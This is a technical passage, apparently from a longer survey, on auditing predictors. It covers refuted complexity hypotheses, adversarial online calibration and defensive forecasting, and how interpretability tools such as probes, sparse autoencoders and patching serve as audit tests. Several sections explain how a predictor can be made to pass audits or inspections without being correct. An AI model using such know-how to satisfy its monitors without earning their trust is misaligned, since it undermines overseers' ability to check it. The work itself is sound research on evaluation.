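In November 2026, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir published *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*. The hypothesis in the title held that the best known method, which relies on fast matrix multiplication, was essentially optimal. That method takes time d^(ωk/3), where ω is the exponent for multiplying matrices, currently about 2.37. According to Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof (2026), in *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^{5.97}) time and O(log n) space*, the new algorithm counts cliques of any sufficiently large fixed size k in time

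d^((ω/3 − c)k)

where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on k. The exponent is still proportional to k, so only the constant in front has changed. Theorem 5 needs only some α above 0, and it survives with a smaller one.

In the same paper, Dwork and colleagues also proved a sharper result, that if the old method was optimal, passing the tests was as hard as computing Nature's outcomes exactly, up to small factors. That assumption no longer holds, so the result no longer applies.

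Other conjectures of this kind were refuted in the same weeks. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, gives an algorithm that counts cliques in networks whose links join h members at a time. It takes time O(d^((1−δ)k)), where δ is positive and depends only on h. The hypothesis had said that no algorithm could take much less time than d^k. A second refutation, *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026), notes that the new 3SAT algorithms don't settle the full Max-kSAT Hypothesis, a related conjecture about satisfying as many conditions as possible. It uses its own methods to refute a much weaker hypothesis than that one. The 3SUM conjecture said that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps, but Chukhin reports an algorithm that takes O(n^1.9992). This matters for the ladder because Dwork and colleagues cite the general version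 of that conjecture, for sums of k numbers, as further evidence that cliques are hard to find.

All three refuted conjectures named an exact exponent, and the new algorithms lower it by a constant factor. This doesn't contradict the claim that the exponent grows in proportion to k, but it makes the claim look less secure. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) recalls that part of the case for the hyperclique hypothesis was that people had tried to beat it and failed. Fischer says that the refutation is "almost entirely due to AI", so decades of failed attempts by people are weaker evidence than they used to be.

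A faster algorithm for one clique size would also lower α for many others. Suppose an algorithm could count cliques of size 100 in time d¹⁰. To count cliques of size 200, we could treat each linked pair as one member of a larger network with up to d² members, then count cliques of size 100 there in time d²⁰. The same method works for every multiple of 100, so α would be at most 0.1 for all of them.

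#### What supports the assumption now

Stefan Szeider proposed a direct replacement for ETH on October 30, 2026. His *k × k Clique Hypothesis* concerns the task of finding a clique with one member from each row of a k × k grid in which some pairs of members are linked. Trying every choice takes about k^k = 2^(k log k) steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm takes only 2^(o(k log k)). Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, reports Szeider's proof that the hypothesis rules out finding cliques of size k in time F(k)·d^(o(k)), for any computable function F.

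The grouping trick splits the grid's 100 rows into five blocks of 20 and treats each of the 100²⁰ or so ways to choose from a block as one member of a new network. A clique of size 5 in this network solves the whole grid. If we can find one in time d^(5α), where d is the number of members, the grid takes roughly 100^(100α) steps. An algorithm with a smaller α therefore lowers only the constant in the exponent. Brunner and colleagues note that this is the November result's only effect on the hypothesis.

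A weaker and much older assumption is FPT ≠ W[1]. It says that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time F(k)·d^c with the same power c for every k. Molter describes its role in parameterized complexity as analogous to that of P ≠ NP, and the k × k hypothesis implies it. FPT ≠ W[1] doesn't give the bound d^(αk), but together with Theorem 6.4 it seems to imply the main conclusion, that for every c there is a ladder whose tests take about d³ steps and which no predictor running in time d^c can pass. This is an inference from the theorem, not a published result.

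Both arguments need slightly stronger hypotheses than the ones Molter states. Molter's versions rule out a single deterministic algorithm that works for all k, while Theorem 6.4 requires that randomized algorithms fail too, including ones designed for one particular k.

Nobody can yet prove such a lower bound for general circuits without an unproven assumption. Chukhin proves that circuits with a fixed number of layers need d^(Ω(k)) gates to detect cliques of size k, even when k grows as a small power of d. For circuits with no limit on the number of layers, nobody has proved that even one problem in NP needs more than a constant times as many gates as input bits.

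The PSPACE version of the ladder does not depend on ETH. If BPP equalled PSPACE, randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and the new 3SAT algorithms are far slower than that.

### The argument for giving auditors queries

Dwork and colleagues present the lower bound as the first scientific grounds for the political argument that auditors should be able to query the predictor. They argue that auditors who can query it may be able to run much stronger tests with the same amount of computation.

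The clique ladder supports this for at least one Nature. A developer can build a predictor that passes every sample-access test of about d³ gates and is only about 1/ε² times larger than those tests. If αk is well above 3, this predictor is far too small to compute the top rung, so it fails one of the tests that use queries. Auditors with the same budget but only the records would approve it. The earlier example with partners separated the two levels without an unproven assumption, but its predictor needed a table with 2⁵⁹ entries. In the clique example, both the predictor and Nature's outcomes take only polynomial time to compute for fixed k.

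But Dwork and colleagues built this Nature for the proof. They needed outcomes on one rung to follow from outcomes on the rung below, and they needed a way to correct errors. There is no reason to expect either in data about reoffending or cancer survival. Software may come closer, since whether a program crashes can depend on whether the components it calls crash. The theorem shows that query access can reveal faults that don't show up in records, but not how often this happens with the predictors auditors meet in practice.

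This also makes a failed audit harder to interpret. On the ladder, every predictor fast enough to run in practice fails some test, however careful its developer was. If a predictor is correct through rung 5 and returns 1/2 above it, the developer can repair rung 6 by computing each answer from about d answers on rung 5. The repaired predictor then fails on rung 7, and each further repair makes it about d times slower.

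## Forecasting in sequence when the forecaster's rule is known

All the guarantees so far assume that Nature fixes its probabilities without regard to the predictor. That is reasonable for cancer survival, but a fraudster who knows how a bank's software scores payments can choose a payment that the software scores as safe. To cover such situations, researchers study a game played in rounds. In round t, a case x_t arrives, the forecaster announces a probability p_t that the outcome will be yes, and then the outcome y_t appears. The forecaster's rule may use all earlier cases and outcomes, and the opponent who picks the outcomes may know the rule. The cases need not come from any distribution, so the guarantees concern averages over the T rounds played.

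### Why a deterministic rule fails

Suppose the rule is deterministic, so the past and the current case settle the forecast. The opponent can run the rule, learn the forecast in advance, and choose

outcome = 1 if the forecast is below 1/2
outcome = 0 otherwise

David Oakes and Philip Dawid published this kind of argument in 1985. If it rains on every day when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%, and on no other day, then each forecast differs by at least 50 percentage points from how often it rains on the days that receive it.

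A sample-access test needs only a few gates to detect this. It returns 1 if the outcome is the one the formula gives, which is always the case for real outcomes. On outcomes drawn from the forecasts, it returns 1 at most half the time, because the formula never picks the more likely outcome under the forecast. The test's advantage is therefore at least 1/2, however large or sophisticated the deterministic rule is.

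Algorithm 1 avoids this problem because Nature's probabilities stay the same while the algorithm corrects the predictor. When cases come from a fixed distribution, *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that a deterministic predictor can pass any finite family of bounded tests with a nearly optimal number of samples.

### Hiding a coin toss

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who may randomise can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, on any sequence of outcomes. An opponent who picks the outcomes may know the rule, including the chance of each possible forecast, but must choose each outcome before learning which forecast was drawn. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, call this the usual model, in which the opponent sees everything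 except the randomisation. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, journals repeatedly rejected the result on the grounds that it "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report.

Hart's own short proof starts with a forecaster who knows the opponent's strategy. This forecaster can work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the average calibration error, and chance fluctuations over T days add at most ½·√(N/T). With T = N³, the forecaster can therefore keep the total to at most 1/N against any known strategy. If the game is finite, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a single randomised strategy achieves the same bound against every opponent. For an average error of 10%, 1,000 days are enough.

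This proof doesn't construct the strategy. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple one. For each forecast c on the grid, the forecaster tracks an excess G(c), which is the number of rainy days that followed forecast c minus the number expected at that probability. If it rained on seven of ten days with a forecast of 40% and on four of ten days with a forecast of 50%, the excesses are 3 and −1. The forecaster then announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, so the excesses weighted by these probabilities sum to zero.

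To see why this helps, consider the sum of all the squared excesses. A day with forecast c and outcome y changes it by 2·G(c)·(y − c), plus a term that is never above 1. The average of G(c)·(y − c) over the toss is

rain: ¼ · 3 · 0.6 − ¾ · 1 · 0.5 = 0.075
no rain: ¼ · 3 · (−0.4) + ¾ · 1 · 0.5 = 0.075

The opponent's choice does not affect the result, which is small because the two forecasts are close together. If some forecast has an excess of zero, the forecaster announces that forecast. Otherwise, there are always two neighbouring forecasts with excesses of opposite sign. A variant that uses average errors instead of totals guarantees a long-run calibration error of at most half a grid step.

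The forecaster has to keep very little secret. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, notes of a similar algorithm that "the randomization only hides the last digit of the forecast". An opponent using the Oakes–Dawid formula needs to know which side of 1/2 the forecast falls on, and the toss hides this when the two candidate forecasts lie on opposite sides of 1/2.

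### Passing a test without knowing anything

Hart's argument also applies to tests other than calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, applied a minimax theorem to any test that takes a sequence of forecasts and outcomes and returns pass or fail. If a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes the test with high probability, whatever those probabilities are, then some randomised rule passes it with high probability on every sequence. A forecaster can use this rule without knowing anything about the process that generates the outcomes.

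*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends this to infinite sequences and to all Borel tests, which include any test an inspector is likely to write down. The result depends on experts predicting one period at a time. If an expert must announce a probability distribution over the whole infinite future before any data arrive, there are tests that every true expert passes but no ignorant expert can reliably pass.

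A test of this kind is meant to pass informed forecasters and fail ignorant ones, which Sandroni's theorem shows is impossible. The theorem is good news for a developer who wants outcome indistinguishability, because a distinguisher's output of 1 is not a grade for the forecaster.

A distinguisher can be turned into a graded test. The test counts how often the distinguisher returns 1 on the real outcomes over 10,000 rounds, and the forecaster passes if the count is within 500 of the number expected from the forecasts. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, the chance of failing is at most 2e^(−50), the same bound as for the 10,000 files earlier. With a million distinguishers, the chance of failing any of their tests is below 10^(−15). Sandroni's theorem therefore implies that some randomised rule will almost certainly keep all million advantages at or below 0.05, whatever the outcomes.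 Like Hart's proof, however, the theorem gives no practical way to compute the forecasts.

### A forecast at which no bet pays

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) does without the secret toss. It adds a bettor, Skeptic, who announces a function S before each forecast. If the forecast is p, Skeptic stakes S(p) on yes (a negative value is a bet on no) and gains S(p)·(y − p). Skeptic may have read the forecaster's code and may choose a new S every round. The only restriction is that S must be continuous in p.

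The forecaster looks at S and then applies three rules:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p. Skeptic then bets nothing.
- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1. A bet on yes can't make money when the forecast is already 1.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0.

A continuous function that is never zero can't change sign, so this covers every case. Skeptic never gains, whichever outcome the opponent chooses, so the opponent may see the forecast first.

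In a single round, the gap between a distinguisher's output on the real outcome and its average output on a simulated one is (A(x, 1, p) − A(x, 0, p))·(y − p). The first factor therefore serves as S. For the test that every deterministic forecaster failed, this factor is 1 when p is below 1/2 and −1 otherwise. It is never zero, so no forecast is safe. If we replace the jump with a steep continuous slope, the factor crosses zero near 1/2, and the forecaster can predict the value of p where it crosses.

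#### Many tests at once

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, explain how to handle a whole list of tests. Let Φ(x, p) be the list of their differences, and let V_{t−1} be the list of gaps each test has accumulated before round t:

V_{t−1} = Σ_{s<t} Φ(x_s, p_s)·(y_s − p_s)

The forecaster combines these into one function, S_t(p) = ⟨Φ(x_t, p), V_{t−1}⟩, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If S_t(1) ≥ 0, it forecasts 1. Otherwise, if S_t(0) ≤ 0, it forecasts 0. If neither condition holds, S_t crosses zero between 0 and 1, and a binary search locates the crossing to within 0.001 in about ten evaluations.

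The squared length of the list of gaps then changes as follows:

‖V_t‖² = ‖V_{t−1}‖² + 2·(y_t − p_t)·S_t(p_t) + (y_t − p_t)²·‖Φ(x_t, p_t)‖²

The choice of p_t ensures that the middle term is never positive. If Φ never has a length above M, the last term is at most M². After T rounds the length of V is thus at most M√T, and no test has an average gap above

M/√T

For a single test with differences between −1 and 1, the gap is at most 0.05 after 400 rounds. For a hundred such tests, M is at most 10, so 40,000 rounds are enough to keep the gap within the same limit. The bound holds with certainty on every sequence.

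It also covers combinations of the tests. If a test's difference is a weighted sum of the entries of Φ, with weights v, its average gap is at most ‖v‖·M/√T. The forecaster can even work with infinitely many tests, because S_t depends only on products of two Φ lists, and a function called a *kernel* can compute those products directly.

#### The price of sharp tests

To be continuous, a test that singles out forecasts near some value, say 70%, must fade out gradually. Suppose its weight is 1 at 70% and falls in a straight line to 0 at 65% and 75%. With the kernel that Perdomo and Recht use for calibration, the bound on the average gap after T rounds is about 7.3/√T, which drops below 0.01 after about 530,000 rounds. If the weight falls to 0 within half a percentage point instead, this takes 5.3 million rounds, and if it jumps to 0, the method gives no bound.

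A forecaster can pass such gradual tests and still fail ordinary calibration completely. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) gives an example with the Oakes–Dawid opponent. The forecaster announces 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days, and it never rains after 50.01% and always rains after 49.99%. The forecaster still passes the gradual tests because all its forecasts are close to 50% and it rains on half of all days. Vovk and colleagues point out that an observer who can measure forecasts only to finite precision could not detect this kind of failure. It also hardly matters to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, unless their threshold for taking one is exactly 50%.

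A forecaster who needs ordinary calibration can add randomness back at the end by rounding the forecast at random. The forecaster computes a defensive forecast, say 88%, and announces 90% with probability 0.6 or 85% with probability 0.4. The chance of announcing 90% changes continuously with the underlying forecast, so the guarantee for continuous tests applies to that chance. The opponent may know the 88%, but not which way it will be rounded. With a grid of about T^(1/3) values, the total calibration error over T rounds grows like T^(2/3), an average of T^(−1/3) per round. Gopalan and Hu report that Foster and Vohra achieved the same rate, and that the total error for ordinary calibration can't be made as low as √T.

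### What the forecasts are worth

Defensive forecasts are only as informative as the tests require. If the only test returns the outcome, the method amounts to repeating yesterday's outcome as today's forecast, which is always 0 or 1. Against the Oakes–Dawid opponent, this forecaster assigns probability 0 to the actual outcome every day, yet its average forecast over T days is within 1/T of the average outcome.

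Perdomo and Recht describe an even less informative way to succeed. Suppose a forecaster must announce an upper limit each day for the next day's rainfall, and the rain should stay within the limit on 90% of days. The forecaster can meet this target without looking at the weather by announcing the largest possible amount on nine days out of ten and the smallest on the tenth.

Richer tests rule out such tricks. If Φ contains the constant 1, the forecast p and the features of the case, the forecaster's total squared error is at most a multiple of √T above that of the best bounded-size linear rule chosen in hindsight. So if any such rule predicts well, the forecasts do too. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, get a similar guarantee for weighted sums of simple rules from a given class. Their algorithm also drives the error towards zero whenever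 a weak-learning condition holds. It runs only one learner for the class, whereas earlier methods kept many.

### Outcomes with many values

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, extend the method beyond yes-or-no outcomes. Their forecaster announces a probability distribution, for instance over the next word of a text or over rainfall in all fifty US states. How much of it the tests may see depends on the kind of outcome:

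| Outcome | What the tests see of the forecast |
|---|---|
| One of d categories | The whole distribution |
| A number in a fixed range | Its first d moments (averages of the outcome, its square and so on) |
| A vector of bounded length | The mean and covariance |

In each case the tests can form an infinite class defined by a kernel, and the total gap grows no faster than √T. Chance alone would produce a gap of that order even if the forecasts were the true probabilities. Earlier methods handled only yes-or-no outcomes or had to go through the tests one by one.

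Randomisation is used again here, this time to make the computation tractable. When the forecast is a single number, binary search finds a safe one. When it is a list of numbers, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a safe forecast exists if S is continuous, but finding one is computationally intractable in general, even when S is linear. Farina and Perdomo compute a distribution over forecasts that is safe on average, which is much easier. To bring the average error down to ε, their method's total running time grows at most like 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, whereas a simpler version may need 1/ε¹². The guarantee averages over the random draw, so it holds only if the opponent chooses the outcome without knowing which forecast was drawn.

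### What may be public

The forecaster can publish the rule in every one of these methods, along with all past forecasts, outcomes and coin tosses. They differ in whether the current forecast may become known before the outcome is settled:

| Method | Tests | Average error after T rounds | May the opponent see the current forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised calibration | Ordinary calibration | about T^(−1/3) | No |
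| Defensive forecasting, yes-or-no outcomes | Continuous in the forecast | about T^(−1/2) | Yes |
| *Defensive Generation* | Classes given by a kernel | about T^(−1/2) | No |

A forecaster whose rule is public can pass discontinuous tests only if it uses coin tosses that its opponent can't predict. If the program takes its tosses from a pseudorandom generator and the seed is stored in the code, anyone who reads the code can compute every toss, and the Oakes–Dawid opponent can again choose outcomes that make the forecaster fail. Publishing the code is harmless if the tosses come from a physical source and happen only after the outcome is settled. A neural network with fixed weights and no random input makes no tosses, so only the guarantee for continuous tests is available to it.

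That guarantee also requires the forecaster to receive each outcome before making the next forecast, because it works by correcting past errors. When forecasting five-year survival, each round would take five years, so 400 rounds would take 2,000 years.

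## Where tools that read activations and weights fall

Most interpretability work falls in the simpler setting where cases come from a fixed distribution and the network's weights no longer change. The important factors in that setting are how much of the network a tool reads after the case arrives and how many times it must rerun the network. At ε = 0.1, a developer can make a network pass every small test that reads its activations on the current case by adding about 400 times as many gates as one test has. If each test may rerun the network ten times, the best general bound on the network's final size has more than 170 digits.

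### What goes in and what comes out

A *linear probe* takes one layer's activations on one input, multiplies each by a coefficient fitted beforehand on labelled examples, adds up the products and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Once fitted, the probe needs only activations that the network computes anyway.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) defines probes more broadly, as functions of the weights and the input that return 0 or 1. It measures a probe's quality by

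γ = specificity + sensitivity − 1

A probe's sensitivity is the share of cases with a given property for which it answers yes, and its specificity is the share of cases without the property for which it answers no. Random guessing gives γ = 0, and a perfect probe has γ = 1.

A distinguisher needs the outcome as an input, which a probe lacks. We can turn a probe into a distinguisher by returning 1 when the probe's answer matches the outcome on the file. Suppose the probe looks for signs that the outcome will be yes, half of all outcomes are yes, and the predictor always outputs 1/2. The probe's answer matches the outcome with probability (specificity + sensitivity)/2 on genuine files and 1/2 on simulated files, so the test has advantage γ/2, where γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

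A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Researchers call the entries *features* and hope that each corresponds to a recognisable concept. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) sorts a language model's multiple-choice answers into four groups (certain or uncertain, right or wrong) and looks for features that are more active in one group than in another. It selects features on one set of questions and checks them on a separate set, which avoids evaluating a test on the same data that suggested it.

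Some newer tools are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. If such a tool is asked whether a piece of code will crash, a test can compare its answer with what happened. Like a probe, the tool needs only the activations from one case, but it may be as large as the network it reads.

Gradients need more computation. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each input or internal value. Computing one requires a *backward pass*, which works from the output back through the weights and takes a small multiple of the computation of an ordinary run. A network doesn't run a backward pass when it makes a prediction, so a test that uses gradients has to run one itself. *LeakBoost* (2026), an attack that tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data, assumes access to gradients as well as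 to activations from any layer.

In *activation patching*, a researcher copies activations from the network's run on one case into its run on another. In *steering*, the researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to a layer's activations. Both methods require rerunning every layer after the change. Patching each layer of a 32-layer network in turn takes about as much compute as 16 full runs, since each rerun covers half the network on average.

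Researchers can also set chosen features to zero, convert the list back into activations and resume the model's computation from there. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) found that doing this to individual features had a negligible effect on whether answers were correct. Its method instead steers the model using a prediction of the model's error, computed from the activations. If correctness generally depends on many features at once, tests that remove one feature at a time will detect little effect, and testing combinations takes many more reruns.

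Weight analysis may not need a case. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) classifies features from the weights alone, using thresholds on three computed quantities. The paper compares this rule with a large language model's classifications of 1,000 features that met all three thresholds and 1,000 that met none, for each layer and setting sampled. The two methods agreed reliably. An auditor can finish such an analysis before any case arrives, so its result is the kind of summary that lunchtime tests use. A test of the weights needs code access only if it analyzes them anew for each case.

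The last method is to fine-tune a copy of the network. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) trains a *LoRA*, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen language model, to predict what kind of answer the model will give. Under the paper's theory, the model's confidence should be calibrated if this is easy to learn. An auditor can do the training in advance, but the result is a long summary. A LoRA with a million 16-bit weights has 16 million bits, which by the earlier formula adds about 1.1 billion files per round at ε = 0.1. Using the tuned copy on a new case also takes another full run of the network.

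### Activation-reading tests

None of the four levels describes a probe well. A sample-access test sees too little, and a code-access test may see far more than the probe uses. We can define a level in between. Let a(i) be the list of all the values that the predictor's circuit computes on case i, including the final prediction. An *activation-reading test* is a function A(i, o, a(i)), and the predictor passes if every such test in the class satisfies

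| Pr[A(i, o*, a(i)) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ, a(i)) = 1] | ≤ ε

Every sample-access test is also an activation-reading test, because the prediction is one of the values in a(i). A test with s two-input gates can read at most 2s of the values. The test may also have some of the weights built in, since they are the same for every case.

At the code-access level, unlike the first three, two programs that make the same predictions can get different verdicts, because the verdict can depend on how a program arrives at its predictions.

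#### An ignored value

Take the hidden halves in the version where the cases are 60-bit strings and a coin toss has fixed each outcome. Suppose the predictor looks up the true outcome in a gigantic table, holds it as an internal value h(i), and then ignores it and outputs 1/2. (In the cryptographic version, a short formula and a key can replace the table.)

An activation-reading test can return 1 when h(i) equals the outcome on the file. They match on every genuine file and on half of the simulated ones, so the test's advantage is 1/2. An oracle-access test gets the answer 1/2 to every query, so its queries provide no information. By the earlier counting argument, almost certainly no oracle-access test with a billion gates has an advantage above 0.001.

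#### Partners again

The example with partners shows that oracle access can also reveal information that activations do not. In it, the predictor outputs 1/2 for every case in the second half, and a test can gain an advantage of 1/4 with a single query about the case's partner.

Suppose the circuit first checks which half the case is in. If the case is in the second half, the circuit replaces the remaining 59 bits with zeros before they reach the lookup table. All second-half cases then produce the same values inside the table, so those values contain no information about the outcome. An activation-reading test with a billion gates almost certainly has no more than the tiny advantage that a sample-access test of the same size could have.

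A less careful programmer might do the lookup first and then check which half the case is in. The predictions would be identical, but an internal value would equal the true outcome of every second-half case. An activation-reading test could compare that value with the file and gain the full 1/4 without making a query.

So neither activation-reading nor oracle access is strictly stronger than the other. Activation-reading gives the test the inside of the network on a single case, while oracle access gives it only predictions, but on as many cases as it can query. A code-access test that is large enough to run the predictor can do both. Other levels of access are possible besides the four in the original paper, such as letting a test read the activations on ten cases of its choice.

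### Repairing the predictor

We can run Algorithm 1, the correction procedure from earlier, on the predictor with the ignored value. The failing test returns 1 when h(i) matches the outcome. So the difference between its answers for a "yes" and a "no" is 1 where h(i) = 1 and −1 where h(i) = 0. Each update moves the predictions by half of Δ, the test's signed advantage:

| | Prediction if h(i) = 1 | Prediction if h(i) = 0 | Δ | Average squared distance from p* |
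|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| After one update | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.0625 |
| After two updates | 7/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.0156 |
| After three updates | 15/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0.0039 |

At ε = 0.1 the algorithm stops after three updates because 1/16 is below the limit. A programmer who noticed the ignored value would output it directly and be right in every case.

### What the corrections cost

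Theorem 5.2 of Dwork and colleagues bounds the predictor's size for sample-access tests. In the construction, a wire carries the current prediction to the failing test without adding to the circuit's size. Wires can carry every other value in the circuit in the same way, so including a test that reads activations adds no more to the size than including one that reads only the prediction.

Let N_t be the number of gates after t updates, and let each test have at most s gates. As before, an update adds two copies of the failing test and at most s gates of arithmetic:

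N_{t+1} ≤ N_t + 2s + s = N_t + 3s

For a developer who starts from an existing network, the limit on updates is still 4/(3ε²), so a network with N gates grows to at most

N + 3s · 4/(3ε²) = N + 4s/ε²

or N + O(s/ε²), ignoring the loss from rounding. The finished predictor passes every activation-reading test with up to s gates, including tests that read the values inside the corrections.

In a language model with eight billion weights and 4,096 activations per layer, a linear probe on one layer has about four million gates, counting roughly a thousand gates for each multiplication. At ε = 0.1, the corrections need up to 1.6 billion gates. Running the network on a single word takes about eight trillion, so the corrections add at most about 0.02%.

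This bound comes from adapting the proof of Theorem 5.2. Apparently nobody has published it, though a few searches can't rule that out. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), which proves the result about "unlucky" network sizes, is the closest work. Its proof attaches an auditing network to the predictor, making a network about as large as the two together. If the audit found a violation, this larger network can have a lower squared error. The auditors in that paper see the input and the prediction, but not the activations.

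As with other tests, an auditor who finds an activation-reading test that the model fails can also use it to improve the model, because adding the test to the model lowers its average squared error.

The guarantee applies only to one particular circuit. If the developer trains a new network to reproduce the corrected predictions, that network has different activations and may fail tests that the old one passed.

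### Choosing what to read

The bound on size does not cover how much data a developer needs to find the failing tests. A large network has many internal values that tests could read, but the number of files needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. There are fewer than e^45,000 tests that have up to 1,000 gates and read from a billion bits of internal values. At ε = 0.1, about 4.5 million files per round are enough, up to a constant factor, compared with 1.7 million for the sample-access tests in the earlier example.

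Narrower classes of tests need fewer files. Suppose each test picks ten of 16,384 sparse autoencoder features and returns 1 if the outcome is 1 and at least one of those features is active. There are about e^82 ways to choose the features, so about 8,200 files per round are enough. For linear probes on 4,096 activations, standard learning theory gives about 410,000 files per round, which is the probe's 4,097 adjustable numbers divided by ε².

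The search itself can be easy or hopeless. Suppose a test's difference A(i, 1, a(i)) − A(i, 0, a(i)) is a weighted sum w·a(i) of the activations in one layer, where neither w nor the list a(i) is ever longer than 1. Its advantage is

| w · E[a(i) · (o* − p(i))] |

The expectation is a single vector, which the developer can estimate by averaging over files. The test with the largest advantage has weights that point in the same direction as this vector, and its advantage is the vector's length. If that length is below ε, the predictor passes every test of this form.

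Probes that must answer yes or no are harder to search, and nobody knows a fast method for finding the best one for every distribution of cases. The ignored value in the example would be easy to find, since a developer can check a billion wires one at a time. But if the network held the outcome in encrypted form, finding the test that the predictor fails would mean breaking the encryption, even if that test fell within the size bound.

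### Tools that run the network again

The small size bound depends on reading values that the circuit already computes. Patching, steering and backward passes need values that the predictor doesn't compute. Each rerun therefore adds a copy of the current predictor, including all earlier corrections, as each query does in the oracle-access construction. With ten reruns per test and ε = 0.1, the bound is more than 10¹⁷⁵ times the original network's size. A patch that replaces the whole input with another case is equivalent to a query about that case, so the lower bound from clique counting also applies, under the same assumption, to any class of tests that includes such patches.

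Developers can avoid this growth if the tests rerun only the original network, not the corrected predictor. The original network is a fixed function, so we can build it into each test and treat a test with q reruns as an ordinary sample-access test with s + qN gates. With ten reruns, each update adds about 20N gates, so 133 updates add roughly 2,700 times as many gates as the original network has. The total is still large, but it grows with 1/ε² rather than exponentially. But the guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who patches the system people use, since that system includes the corrections.

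In the table, N is the size of the existing network and s that of a test, without any reruns:

| Tool | What it reads once the file has arrived | Extra runs of the network | Bound on the final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations on this case | None | N + O(s/ε²) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Activations on this case | None | N + O(s/ε²) |
| Model that describes activations in words | Activations on this case | None | N + O(s/ε²), but s may be as large as N |
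| Gradient | Activations and weights | A few | Exponential in 1/ε² |
| Patching, steering, zeroing features | Activations after a change | At least one, often partial | Exponential in 1/ε² |
| Copy fine-tuned in advance | The copy's output on this case | One | Exponential in 1/ε² |
| Weight analysis in advance | A short summary | None | N + O(s/ε²), with more data |
| Weight analysis for each case | Possibly all the weights | Depends on the analysis | The code-access bounds, up to doubly exponential in 1/ε² |

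The same tool can move between rows. An auditor who uses patching to find an important direction in the activations, then fits a probe for that direction, has done the heavy computation before the file arrives. The remaining test is a linear probe with a summary built in.

### Calibration within groups of similar activations

Sample-access tests correspond to calibration within groups of cases. If the tests may also read activations, the groups become sets of cases that a small circuit can pick out using those activations. Researchers have produced and measured this kind of calibration without describing it in terms of distinguishers.

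*Scaffolding Sets* (Burhanpurkar, Deng and colleagues, 2021) builds a new predictor from a network's intermediate layer, which has r activations. The method divides the range of the first activation into B parts with equal numbers of training cases, then divides each part in the same way by the second activation, and so on. This gives B^r cells of cases with similar activations. The new predictor ignores the network's output and returns the average outcome among the training cases in the same cell. With K cells and n cases, its calibration error in every cell is at most of order √(K·log(K/δ)/n), except with a small probability that depends on δ.

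Unlike multi-calibration in general, calibration in these cells can also bring the predictor close to p*. This happens if the cells are small and p* is nearly a smooth function of the activations, because p* then hardly varies within a cell. Nobody can check this condition on real data, so Burhanpurkar and colleagues also prove a "no harm" result. It shows that, under milder conditions, the new predictor is at most slightly further from p* than the original network, by an amount that shrinks as the data grow.

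To measure the distance from p*, they needed data with a known p*, so they took 50,000 training images of handwritten digits and set the probability of "yes" to a tenth of the digit. A 9, for example, got 90%. They drew yes-or-no labels from these probabilities and trained a network on the labels alone. Its second-to-last layer had four neurons, which gave B⁴ cells. For B from 2 to 6, the cell averages were closer to the true probabilities than the network's own output. At B = 6, there are about 39 images per cell, and a cell average has a standard error of up to 0.08. At B = 9, there are only 7.6 images per cell, the standard error can reach 0.18, and the method no longer helps.

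In another experiment, they froze all but the last two layers of a trained network and retrained those two on the true probabilities, which substantially reduced the error. The earlier layers evidently contained information about p* that the output had not reflected. This is a milder form of the ignored value in the example above.

Cutting a layer into cells works only if the layer has very few activations. With 4,096 activations, even splitting each one in two would give 2^4096 cells. One alternative is to look at a case's neighbours. *Local Calibration* (2021) measures calibration in a neighbourhood of adjustable size around each prediction, and notes that the measure is only as good as the feature space used to decide which cases are close.

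*Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) estimates each probability from the outcomes of the 50 nearest cases in a network's learned features. In a region chosen beforehand, these estimates were on average 0.0969 away from the true probabilities, compared with 0.1067 for the network's own output. The improvement is no larger than the spread of ±0.0098 reported for the network's figure. The paper recommends such estimates only as corrections in selected regions.

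#### Language models

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured calibration at each layer of two 32-layer language models. For English, calibration improved through the last layer. For many other languages, it was best in late intermediate layers, from layer 24 in one model and layer 26 in the other, and then got worse towards the output. A sample-access test can already detect poor calibration in the final answer, but the activations add a better-calibrated number that a developer could use to repair it.

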